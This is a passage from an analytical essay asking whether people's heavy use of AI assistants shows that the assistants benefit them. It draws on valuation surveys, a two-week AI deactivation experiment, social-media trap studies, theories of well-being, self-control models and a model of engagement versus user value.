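The $500 cap works in the same direction. A user who would want $3,000 counts as if they wanted $500, which makes the total conservative but may exaggerate the growth. Collis reports the same $98 average, dates the survey to the end of 2024, and lists offers only up to $400, which 12.2% of users refused. Joining his seven data points with straight lines and taking the area under them up to $400 also gives $98. If this is the survey behind the 2025 figure, extending the calculation to $500 would add as much as $12, nearly half of the apparent rise to $124.50.

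People pay much less for AI assistants than they say they would need to be paid to give them up. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examined card transactions by 174 million American consumers and found that 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. People can decline to subscribe and still value AI as highly as the survey answers suggest, because a subscription buys only the improvement over a free version that is already quite good. People also tend to ask more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. The card data are better evidence about competition. Between 20% and 45% of subscribers to each major provider stay for a year, which suggests that customers can easily leave a company, though they may be switching to another assistant.

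Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their study is not a full welfare analysis and doesn't count harms such as "digital addiction" or the loss of expertise. This is the most important limit on the argument from heavy use. A high willingness to accept shows that a user strongly wants to keep AI, but finding out whether the user is better off with it requires taking it away.

### Two weeks without AI

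A deactivation experiment is a randomised trial in which some users stop using a product for a set period. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran one with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from any device. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

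The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. They also saw people in person more often (0.18) and felt better supported (0.10). They reported more social interactions each day, and this gap widened over the two weeks. They didn't spend significantly more time socialising on average, but that difference also grew. Working time didn't change detectably.

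About 8% of the fourteen-day group said they had turned to other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes. About 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives, and 9% described worse or mixed interactions.

The experiment found no significant effect on mood or broader psychological well-being. If AI were making these users miserable, we might expect two weeks without it to help, so this null result favours the defender. The loneliness result also has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Dropout was also uneven, at 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the fourteen-day group, although the result remained when the researchers adjusted for dropout.

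Two weeks after the experiment, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, and felt more competent and more in control of their lives. They also said they were using AI less. But among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in the number of messages they sent or the time they spent. Either any lasting change in use was too small or too variable to detect, or people only thought they were using AI less.

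Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not among people who spent more time with AI each day. If this holds up, an auditor who looked for harm only among the heaviest daily users would be checking the wrong group.

### Do the two results conflict?

Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, or about $171 a month. On the fitted curve, about 25% of users would refuse that much, and they hold about 88% of the surplus. The conversion is rough, since people may not value a month of AI at four times a week of it, and more than 25% of daily users would probably refuse. Even so, the experiment excluded the people who account for most of the $172 billion, so it can't show that their valuations are wrong.

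The results are also compatible for the people who did take part. Someone can be slightly less lonely without ChatGPT and still be right to value it at $30 a week, because loneliness is only one of the things they care about. A participant who asks a sister for a recipe instead of asking ChatGPT gets a conversation, but it takes longer and she may not know the recipe.

The valuations would be too high if users did not take the loneliness into account. A user who knows that asking an assistant means a little less company, and prefers it anyway, has already lowered their price accordingly. But it seems more likely that users have never noticed the effect, because few people think about their social lives when they ask how long to boil an egg. Researchers could test this directly by asking the same people for their price again after two weeks without AI. The price should fall if people learned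 that they were better off without it.

This also exposes a gap in premise 3, which treats manipulation and addiction as the exceptions to the rule that choice shows welfare. The person with the recipe may be neither manipulated nor addicted, and may simply miss a side effect that is tiny on each occasion. A defender can reply that every product has side effects and that people can't be expected to account for them all. That's fair, but it means that an experiment like this one can meet the burden of proof without any sign of compulsion or deceit.

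Researchers found a similar pattern with Facebook, where users want a substantial payment to leave. Summarising earlier deactivation experiments, Zhao and colleagues write that staying off social media can increase offline social activity and improve subjective well-being. The effects of giving up AI assistants look narrower so far, since users' social lives improved but their mood did not.

### Products that people use and wish did not exist

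There is another reason a high price for leaving may not show a benefit. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students what they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They used real payments and a procedure that rewards people for stating their true price. They then varied what everyone else was doing.

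| Offer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only you leave | You want $55 | You want $47 |
| You leave when the other participants are leaving | You want $39 | You want $37 |
| All participants leave together, including you | You would pay $24 | You would pay $6 |

These averages cover active users. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone, including themselves, to be off the platform. When *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) included students who didn't use TikTok, the average payment to switch it off rose to $43.

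The explanation is that other people's use of a platform makes it worse to be a non-user. Let u(1, X) be what a student gets from using a free platform when a fraction X of others use it, and u(0, X) what they get from staying off it. The usual measure of surplus is u(1, X) − u(0, X), which compares using the platform with staying off it while others use it. To find out whether the platform makes the student better off, we should compare using it with a world in which nobody does, u(1, X) − u(0, 0). If we set u(0, 0) to zero, the two measures differ by u(0, X). For TikTok, the first is $55 and the second is −$24, so u(0, X) is −$79. The average user would rather be on TikTok than left out, mainly because other people are on it.

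To check whether the students just dislike technology companies, or other people staring at their phones, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps. The value students placed on the apps fell when everyone had to give them up, but it stayed large and positive. The sample is a more serious problem, because only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Students in the Instagram survey also thought there was only about a 45% chance that the mass deactivation would happen, although those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less.

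Each of these students may be choosing correctly, without being addicted, manipulated or confused, and many would still be better off if the product disappeared. The valuations of AI measure what one user would want to be paid to give up their assistant while everyone else keeps theirs, so they could miss the same sort of trap.

### Assistants at school and at work

A trap seems unlikely for many uses. A recipe from an assistant is about as useful whether or not the neighbours use assistants too, which makes it more like a map than like TikTok. A trap seems more likely at school and work, where people are often judged against each other.

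The best evidence comes from *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much parents of teenagers would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. One in a hundred parents, chosen at random, received either the subscription or money, depending on their answer. In the main experiment, with 993 parents, the amount they would pay rose by $1.83 for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using AI. It was more than 60% higher in the scenario where 80% of other teenagers used AI than in the one where 20% did.

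The researchers also told some parents about a field experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT later did nearly 20% worse on a test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effects, and 57% of them would prefer that no students were allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of parents who hadn't read about the risk. But they were willing to pay about as much as before.

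In follow-up experiments, hearing that more teenagers used AI did not significantly raise parents' opinion of its quality or reduce their support for a ban. This suggests that parents were not simply taking other families' use as a sign that AI is good. The published version, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, attributes the effect mainly to social pressure. Still, when parents who favoured a ban explained why they let their own child use AI, only about 20% mentioned falling behind, though this was the most common type of answer. The parents were also buying for their teenagers, who might value the subscription quite differently.

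This suggests a second reason to doubt that students who have an assistant write their essays benefit from it. They may use it partly because their classmates do and grades are relative. But AI may also help students learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial in which 211 undergraduates studied with or without permission to use AI. A week later, those with permission scored 3.9 percentage points higher on a test, and they had enjoyed learning more. If students learn more with AI, a general rise in its use could leave most of them better off, even if they adopted it to keep up with classmates.

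Evidence about work is thinner. Some of the students in *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were reluctant to use AI but felt they had to, because peers who used it wrote code faster and might be more employable. They were in the programmer's situation, a few years earlier in their careers. Social pressure can also reduce use. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes a field experiment in an online labour market in which workers relied on AI less when an evaluator could see it, because they feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement. Their usage when observed therefore understated how much they wanted to use AI.

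A natural next experiment would be to ask programmers how much money they would want to give up assistants while other programmers kept them, and then how much they would want if every programmer gave them up. If they would want money in the first case but would pay for the second, that would show that programmers are stuck using assistants they would rather no programmer used. It would not show that assistants do more harm than good overall, because the experiment would leave out the customers who get cheaper software.

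## Whether people are better off with what they choose

A user who turns down $100 to go a month without AI wants to keep it. By premise 2, that choice is also the best evidence that keeping it is good for them. Whether this is right depends partly on what makes a life go well, which philosophers disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts their theories into three families. Hedonists think that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think that particular goods, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit people for reasons beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

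### Three accounts of one evening

A hedonist would say that a lonely person's nightly conversations with an assistant are good for that person if they lead to a better balance of pleasure over pain, across the person's whole life, than whatever would have replaced them. It doesn't matter whether the assistant understands anything. Relief from a miserable hour counts in favour of the habit, but if it leads to five emptier years, those count against it. The person's choice is at most a sign of what they expect to enjoy.

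A desire theorist asks what the person wants from the conversation. If they want to take their mind off the day, they get that, but if they want somebody to care about them, they may not, however warm the replies are. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that it isn't real. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, because they want to write the novel and not just feel as if they had. Similarly, a user can feel content after a chat without having got what they wanted from it.

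On an objective list theory, much depends on whether an assistant can supply friendship. If it can't, the evenings might still provide other goods, such as knowledge from talking about astronomy, but they could be bad for the person overall if they took the place of friends. A common objection is that such theories are elitist, because they call things good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Some philosophers respond that something is good for a person only if it also appeals to them, or would if they were informed and rational. Another response, which the encyclopedia links to James Griffin, puts autonomy on the list, so that running one's own life is part of a good life. Making their own choice is then somewhat good for the lonely person, even if the evenings do little for them.

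The strong version of premise 2, that people are by definition better off with whatever they choose, fits only the simplest kind of desire theory. Economists turned to preferences largely because pleasure and pain are hard to measure and compare. That difficulty is a good reason to measure preferences, but it gives us little reason to think that welfare consists in satisfying them.

### From actual to informed preferences

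The economist John Harsanyi gave better reasons in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He argued that people who give a friend a present mainly want to please the friend, so it isn't obvious that everyone seeks their own pleasure. And if people want things other than the refined states of mind that some philosophers prize, it is hard to see how anyone could prove that they ought to want those states of mind instead. Harsanyi concluded that in judging what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences." He called this principle preference autonomy, and it is probably the best philosophical support for the argument from heavy use.

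But Harsanyi meant people's true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. The preferences their behaviour shows may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of a man with pneumonia who asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than medicine A. He would be better off with A by his own standards, since he would choose it if he knew the facts.

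Harsanyi treated drug addiction as a test case. In his view, an addict who decides after careful thought to quit, and seeks medical help, really prefers to quit even if they keep giving in to the urge, while one who decides just as carefully to carry on really prefers to carry on. This standard is close to reflective endorsement, meaning a person's approval of their own use when they are informed, calm and able to think it over.

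Philosophers reach a similar view by repairing simpler desire theories one at a time. The cases below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia's account.

| What has to be satisfied | A case that causes trouble | What usage figures leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Present desires | An angry boy wants to kill himself to spite his mother | Little, if people do what they most want at the time |
| All the desires in a life, added up | A free drug gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning | Desires at other times |
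| Desires about one's life as a whole | A monk raised in a monastery has no idea what other lives are like | How the person ranks whole lives |
| Desires one would have if fully informed | A brilliant mathematician wants above all to count blades of grass | What the person would want if they knew more |

In Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug, each dose satisfies a strong desire, so a theory that measures welfare by adding up satisfied desires implies that becoming addicted is good for you. A company makes the same mistake if it measures how well off its users are by counting their sessions.

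Peter Railton goes further and holds that what is good for you is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of you would want your actual self to want. A fully informed version of the lonely person might know exactly how to make friends and have no use for an assistant, yet still want the actual, shy person to practise on one. Griffin held that a desire counts when it comes from appreciating what its object is really like. That moves his account towards a list of goods, since most people who understand friendship will want it. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, argues that Harsanyi's reasoning, carried through, leads to happiness as the standard instead of preference. One problem is that adding up satisfied preferences can count the same happiness twice. If a mother wants her son to be happy purely for his sake, his happiness counts once for him and again for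 her.

Each refinement makes the theory more plausible but makes observed choice less useful as evidence. Harsanyi called informed preferences theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. This helps critics less than they might hope, because an auditor can't observe the lonely person's informed preferences either. On Harsanyi's view, the way to find out is to ask what the person concludes after thinking it over.

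### Settling for what is available

Someone can be calm and well informed and still want only what they can get. The social theorist Jon Elster's chapter in Sen and Williams starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare is satisfied preference, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, even though he thinks them sour only because he can't have them. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences.

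Suppose the lonely person's friends have all moved away. After a year of evenings with the assistant, the person says that friends were always tiring and that life is better without them. On Elster's account, people change their preferences in this way without intending to, because it hurts to keep wanting what they can't have. Nobody else has to intend the change either. A company may profit from users' low expectations of other people even if it did nothing to lower them. So adaptation is another case that premise 3 leaves out.

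The person may also have learned something, for example that they enjoy quiet evenings. Elster suggests distinguishing learning from adaptation by looking at what happens when the old situation returns. If a friend moves back and the person soon prefers the friend's company again, the preference for the assistant was probably adaptive. If they still prefer the assistant, they may have learned that it suits them, although Elster notes that some addictions are irreversible too.

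He also proposes, tentatively, a test that uses only rankings. Let P₁ be a person's strict preferences when one set of options is available, and P₂ their strict preferences when another set is. The preferences fail the test if, for some pair of options x and y,

x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

When the friends leave, the lonely person may stop caring much about the difference between an evening with friends and an evening with an assistant. That change passes this test. It would fail if the person had once preferred the friends and came to prefer the assistant. On its own the test is too strict, because it also fails anyone who changes their mind after trying an assistant and finding it better than expected. It works better together with the first test.

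In their introduction, Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams similarly argue that freedom can be valuable to people who, under a severely oppressive regime, lack the courage or experience to desire it. Martha Nussbaum argues that satisfying preferences deformed by poverty and oppression doesn't contribute to a person's well-being. A defender of preferences can reply that many people in such conditions still prefer something better and only took the best option available. The lonely person may be one of them, in which case the theory already implies that they would be better off with friends. The difficulty remains for people whose preferences really have changed.

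Critics of heavy use should be careful with the idea of adaptive preferences, because it is easy to apply to anyone whose life looks poor from outside. Khader warns in *Adaptive preferences* that defining these preferences as a lack of autonomy is especially likely to encourage people to discount what the deprived say about their own lives. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out that Elster's notion describes a process and makes no reference to objective well-being. Someone who is housebound by illness may have adapted to spending evenings with an assistant and be much better off than if they still longed to go to parties. Evidence of adaptation therefore weakens the inference from choice to welfare, but it isn't evidence of harm.

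Adaptation also complicates the alternative of asking people how satisfied they are. Elster discusses a study of American soldiers that found more frustration over promotion where promotion was more likely. One explanation he offers is that people stop suppressing a wish when they see a real chance of fulfilling it. Similarly, an assistant that encouraged the lonely person to join a club might leave them less content for a while.

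### Choice as evidence

*Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* quotes a passage in which Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, proposes that satisfied preferences can serve as evidence of well-being, whichever theory of welfare is true. In the same way, a full restaurant is evidence of good food, although the crowd doesn't make the food good. The evidence is reliable when people seek their own good, know the relevant facts and judge well what will serve their interests.

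The lonely person and the student mostly meet the condition of seeking their own good. The lonely person's evenings are for their own comfort, and the student wants the marks, unless they are taking the course to please a parent. The programmer is a harder case because they may be keeping up the pace partly for their colleagues' sake.

The programmer is the best informed of the three. Code runs or fails within minutes, so in nine hours a day the programmer gets plenty of feedback about the assistant, though much less about whether their own skills are fading. The lonely person knows how last night felt, but may have no idea how a year of such nights would affect their friendships. The student knows their marks and probably knows that they haven't learned much, but can't easily know how much they will later need what they skipped.

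People who know the facts can still judge badly if they decide at a bad moment. The student decides the night before a deadline, when the effort of writing is immediate and the benefit is months away. The lonely person decides late in the evening, when they are tired and the alternative is being alone at home. The programmer, by contrast, decides during working hours and remembers doing the job without an assistant.

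The modest version of premise 2 therefore holds up well for uses where people soon see the results and can compare them with something else. These include recipes, translations, most of the programmer's day and the choice between two assistants, which together make up a large part of what people use assistants for. The lonely person's choice is evidence that tonight's chat is better than an empty evening, but much weaker evidence about whether a year of chats is better than a year that includes some awkward attempts to meet people. The student's choice is good evidence about marks and free time but poor evidence about learning. Zuckerberg's guess that users are right nine times out of ten could be accurate for recipes, but there's no reason to expect the same rate for all of these uses.

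Hausman's view creates problems for both sides. If choice is only evidence of welfare, then so are mood, loneliness and later regret, and the view provides no rule for weighing them against each other. It is also hard to tell whether someone judges their interests well without some idea of what those interests are. In practice, the three theories of welfare overlap enough to help. For example, an evening that leaves someone miserable, frustrates what they most want and loses them a friend is bad for them under all three.

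### Morning and midnight

Some economists would rather not judge people's interests at all. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) keep choice as the standard but adapt it to people whose choices conflict. They think choices deserve respect in themselves, whether or not those choices reflect a deeper preference.

Suppose a user chats until two on Monday night. On Tuesday morning they set the app to stop at midnight, but at midnight they override the limit. To apply the criterion, an analyst first describes the options without saying who chooses or when. The options here are to stop at midnight, at two or at four.

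The analyst then separates out what Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions, which are features of a situation that may affect the choice but aren't part of what is chosen. To identify them, the analyst asks whether a feature would stay the same if someone else decided on the person's behalf. A car's colour would, so a planner who must give you a red car or a green one can sensibly ask which you would pick. The hour at which you decide is an ancillary condition because it doesn't carry over to the planner's decision.

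Next comes a record of what the user would choose under each condition. Suppose it looks like this:

| Time of choice | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the morning, for that night | Stop at midnight | Stop at two | Stop at four |
| At midnight | Stop at two | Stop at midnight | Stop at four |

One option is better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. In symbols, let X be a set of options, d an ancillary condition, C(X, d) whatever the person would choose from X under d, and G the collection of situations that count. Then x is better than y, written x P* y, if

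y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y.

By this criterion, stopping at midnight and stopping at two are both better than stopping at four. The criterion does not rank midnight against two, because the user picks each of them at some point when the other is available.

The criterion never ranks options in a circle, even for people who fail the consistency tests for revealed preference. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z and z above x. A person offered all three could not choose any of them, because each is ranked below another available option. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that people always choose something from a set, so such a circle is impossible. They also prove that no other criterion settles more comparisons without overruling some choice that counts.

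Asking the user which of the two choices should prevail can't show whether choices made away from the conversation deserve more weight than choices made during it. Bernheim and Rangel argue that the user would have to answer before midnight, away from the conversation, as they were when they set the limit.

We can decide between conflicting choices if we have independent evidence that the person misunderstood their options in one of the situations. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who picks one option after hearing a description and another after reading part of it. If we learn that the room was dark while they were reading, we ignore the second choice. People may also fail to pay attention, forget something important or wrongly predict what will happen.

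Suppose that at midnight the user regularly says "ten more minutes" and then chats for two hours. They thought they were choosing to stop at ten past twelve, so the analyst has good reason to leave the midnight choice out of G. That leaves only the morning choice, which makes stopping at midnight better. But if the user reliably forgets by breakfast how bad the nights are, the morning choice is the mistaken one, and chatting until two is better. An auditor's disapproval of late nights is irrelevant in either case.

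The same rule helps us interpret the student's regret in June more exactly. If the student says, "I didn't realise the exam would cover this," that suggests they misunderstood the choice in autumn. If they only say that they wish they had worked harder, the autumn choice still counts. Bernheim and Rangel would also treat young children's choices as suspect from the start, which matters for apps with young users. When almost all of a person's choices are suspect, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound, and accept that this is paternalism.

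### When the criterion is silent

An obvious objection is that the criterion gives little guidance in the cases people argue about. Bernheim and Rangel concede that it can be very coarse when conflicts are severe. If a company moves a reminder from breakfast to midnight and changes nothing else, it has changed only an ancillary condition, and under the criterion the welfare effect of such a change alone is, by definition, always ambiguous. This makes the criterion hard to use for judging the design of an app.

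Bernheim replies in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that, under useful theories of behaviour, people's choices are generally fairly coherent, so the criterion can rank many of their options. For someone who looks up recipes and would make the same choice at any hour, it agrees with ordinary revealed preference. As conflicts between a person's choices shrink, its rankings approach the ordinary ones. Where it doesn't rank two options, a criterion that did would have to favour either the user's choice at midnight or their choice in the morning, and that would need a justification.

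A deeper problem is that the criterion can give a clear ranking when one isn't justified. Someone who has adapted to life without friends may choose the assistant in the morning, at midnight and even when a friend is free, without misunderstanding anything. The criterion then ranks the assistant above the friend. Elster would want to know how the preference arose, and a record of choices that starts after the person adapted can't show that.

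Even when the criterion can't rank two options, it can put limits on what one of them is worth. Suppose that at midnight the user would want $20 to stop, but in the morning they would pay $5 to make sure of stopping. By both choices, stopping would be better than continuing if it came with a payment above $20, and worse if it came with a charge above $5. The compensation they need for stopping therefore lies between −$5 and $20, and a survey conducted at only one time of day finds a single point in that range.

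The survey that put the average value of AI at $124.50 a month helps the argument from heavy use in one respect. It asked people to give up AI from the next morning, so those who refused were deciding in advance, not in the middle of a late-night conversation. But people had to keep all of their use or none of it, so they couldn't choose to give up only the nights.

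## Habit and self-control

A user who sets a chatbot app to stop at midnight and then overrides the limit may have a self-control problem, which means using the app more than they would have chosen in advance. Late-night use can also result from habit formation, where use today raises the demand for use later. The same late-night use fits both an economic model in which people with a strong habit still choose well and one in which they don't.

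### Two models of one evening

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published the more favourable model in 1988 and called it rational addiction. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, build on it by giving each user a stock of past use, s, which follows the rule

s_(t+1) = ρ(s_t + x_t).

Here x_t is use in period t, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share that carries over. If ρ is 0.3, an hour of use today adds 0.3 to tomorrow's stock and 0.09 to the next day's. A larger stock makes further use more attractive. It can also affect the user's life directly. Someone who talks to an assistant every evening may get better at asking it things, or may find an evening without it harder to bear.

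In Becker and Murphy's model, the user foresees all of this and weighs it from the start. The lonely person who ends up talking to an assistant for three hours a night expected the habit and judged it worth having. Premise 2, that choice is the best evidence of what is good for people, then holds even for strongly habit-forming use.

In models of present bias, people discount everything in the future by an extra factor. Suppose that another hour with the assistant brings a benefit of 5 now and a harm of 8 tomorrow, mostly through lost sleep, and that the person's factor is 0.6. In the moment, the benefit counts in full and the harm counts as 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so the hour seems worth 5 − 4.8 = 0.2 and the person continues. The day before, both lie in the future, so the hour seems worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.6 × 8 = −1.8 and the person would prefer to skip it.

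The company's logs show one more hour in either case. For a rational addict, that hour shows that the later harm, including any effect of the habit, was below 5. For someone who multiplies later harm by a factor of 0.6, it shows only that the harm was below 5 / 0.6, or about 8.3. The two models make different predictions for any hour whose later harm is between 5 and about 8.3.

People can also be naive about their own future use. Someone who knows that their factor is 0.6 expects to give in, and may want a commitment device, a limit that people place on their own later choices. Someone who is fully naive sees no need for a limit, because they expect to weigh the hour evenly when it comes, see that 5 − 8 is negative and go to bed. Even a small mistake about the factor can upset a person's plans, because anyone whose factor is below 5/8, or 0.625, will be tempted by the hour. A person whose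 factor is 0.6 but who believes it is 0.65 will confidently plan to stop at midnight and then carry on.

### What would tell the models apart

A rational addict has no reason to want a limit, since they already expect to choose well and a limit can only remove options. Toussaert notes that in the standard models, people with present bias may want one. But wanting a limit reveals present bias only in people who know they have it. Naive people reveal theirs by using the product more than they predicted.

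Another test is to pay people to use a product less for a few weeks. If they still use it less after the payments stop, the product is habit-forming. That result is consistent with Becker and Murphy, who also assumed habits. The weeks before the payments start are more informative, because a rational addict who knows the money is coming will cut down early to weaken the habit and make the money easier to earn.

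### The experiment on social media

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran these tests in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. *Digital addiction* (2026), their policy brief for the Brookings Institution's Hamilton Project, summarises the results and updates some of the figures. An app recorded how long participants spent on their phones using Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they averaged 153 minutes a day.

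The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from this use over three weeks. These participants reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

Participants predicted these lasting effects quite accurately but barely acted on their predictions. They knew about the payments three weeks ahead, and if they had fully taken the effects into account, they would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day before the payments began. In the second half of the wait, they cut it by about two minutes a day. People seem to have known that the apps were habit-forming but ignored this when deciding whether to open them. This fits poorly with the theory of rational addiction, which assumes that people act on what they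 foresee.

The researchers also gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, starting the next day. 89% used it without being paid to, and access to the tool reduced average use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. Participants with neither the payments nor the tool were modestly naive about their own future use, underestimating it by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%.

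Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. To get there from the effect of the limits, they add the habit. In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. In their fitted model, each minute of daily use sustains about 0.49 minutes of further daily use through habit in the long run, so removing the temptation altogether would reduce use by

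24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day.

About half of the 31% is therefore a measured effect, and the other half comes from the model. The model also implies that the effect of the limits should have grown as habits faded. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that it shrank slightly instead, and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits. However, weighting the sample to look more like American adults raises the estimated share.

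Participants vary widely around the average. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. Heavy use of a product can therefore be a good choice for one person and an unwanted habit for another.

### Do people want limits they don't need?

Demand for limits may not show a self-control problem. In a laboratory experiment, Ek and Samahita (2019), in *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, gave people a tedious task and the option to surf the internet, and asked what they would pay to have that option removed. They found excess demand for commitment, which suggests that some people pay to remove a temptation they would have resisted. People may also accept a limit because they think the researchers want them to.

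These worries carry less weight in the social media experiment. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, whereas participants who wrongly thought they needed limits would have set ones that made little difference. In the final weeks, long after the last survey that encouraged participants to set limits, 78% still had limits that would have restricted their original use. People who wanted to cut down, or who scored higher on a questionnaire about addiction, benefited more from the limits.

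The surveys guided participants in setting limits that matched their ideal use, and a tool buried in a settings menu would probably have had less effect. Most participants also couldn't override a limit immediately. *SwitchTube* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, stricter tools generally reduced screen time more. So the fact that few people use the weak limits already on their phones is poor evidence that they are happy with their screen time.

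A more basic objection is that the 31% figure depends on treating the choice made in advance as the correct one. By Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, a choice made in advance doesn't automatically take priority over one made at midnight. But participants who could predict the habit and still ignored it seem to have chosen without attending to the consequences, so at least some of the 48 minutes look like a mistake even by this cautious standard.

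### A loss of $20 billion a year

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems on social media cost Americans $20.3 billion a year. They calculate that temptation inflates the apparent value of an hour of use by $1.09. The least valuable of the 24 unwanted minutes a day is therefore worth $1.09 an hour less than whatever else the person would have done, while the most valuable is worth almost as much as the alternative. The average loss is half of $1.09 an hour, or about 22 cents a day and $4.62 over three weeks. They reach the total by scaling this loss to a full year and 254 million social media users.

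They compare this loss with estimates that individual platforms generate between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus. The loss is 7% to 41% of the surplus from a single platform, and a smaller share of their combined surplus.

Defenders of heavy use can fairly claim that people may overuse a product and still benefit greatly from it. The third of minutes that people would rather skip can account for only a small fraction of the value, because those minutes are worth least to them. If the choice is between social media as it is and none, these figures support keeping it.

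Companies that design products rarely face that choice. A critic can reply that a platform could cut most of the unwanted minutes and keep nearly all of the surplus, while a company that trains its product to maximize time spent counts those minutes as a success. The $20.3 billion also leaves out harms that build up over the years, and the surplus estimates may be too high if people stay on a platform mainly because everyone else does. These numbers can't establish whether social media is good or bad overall, but they show that a product can create a large total surplus even if its maker measures success poorly.

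### When a longer session is worth less

A company could make this mistake even if it cared only about its users. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), the user of an online platform has an impulsive side and a far-sighted side. The model takes the far-sighted side's preferences as the user's own. For an assistant, we can treat each reply as one item of content and describe the replies by three numbers:

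- The value v is the average benefit of a reply while the user still has a use for more.
- The span q is the chance, after each reply, that the user still has a use for another.
- The moreishness p is the chance that the impulsive side goes on to the next reply, whatever the far-sighted side wants.

Let W be what the user would get from doing something else for the length of one reply. The expected number of replies in a session, and the session's expected net value, are then

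length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the term with q covers the replies the user wanted, and the term with p covers those that came after the user was done. Each later reply gives the user nothing and leaves them worse off by W. If the net value would be negative, the far-sighted side doesn't open the app.

Suppose that W is 1 and the company tries out some changes to its assistant:

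| Version of the assistant | v | q | p | Replies per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Useful for longer | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Harder to leave | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much harder to leave | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Slower to finish the job | 1.2 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |

An A/B test that measured session length would show the same improvement for a version that is useful for longer, which makes the user better off, and one that is harder to leave, which makes the user worse off. A version that took ten replies to do what five did better would score highest of all, although it does not appeal to the user's impulsive side.

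Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content with the most engagement is not the best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and lower value. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is nearly optimal. For the programmer, these conditions may roughly hold with an assistant that simply answers questions, but a coding assistant that needs ten attempts to fix a bug would break the second.

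If the company pushed moreishness from 0.70 to 0.75, the net value would fall to −0.5 and the user would stop opening the app. Every earlier change had lengthened sessions. So when a heavy user suddenly leaves, like the man in Sotala's essay who deleted ChatGPT after many late-night conversations, the assistant needn't have recently become much worse. The user may have been close to leaving for some time.

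The model gives some support to OpenAI's practice of tracking whether people come back rather than how long they stay, because it assumes that a user's far-sighted side decides whether to start a session. That support is weaker if people start sessions without meaning to, as they may when an assistant is built into a search box. The model also leaves out habit, so it can't describe someone who opens the app each evening because they did so the evening before.

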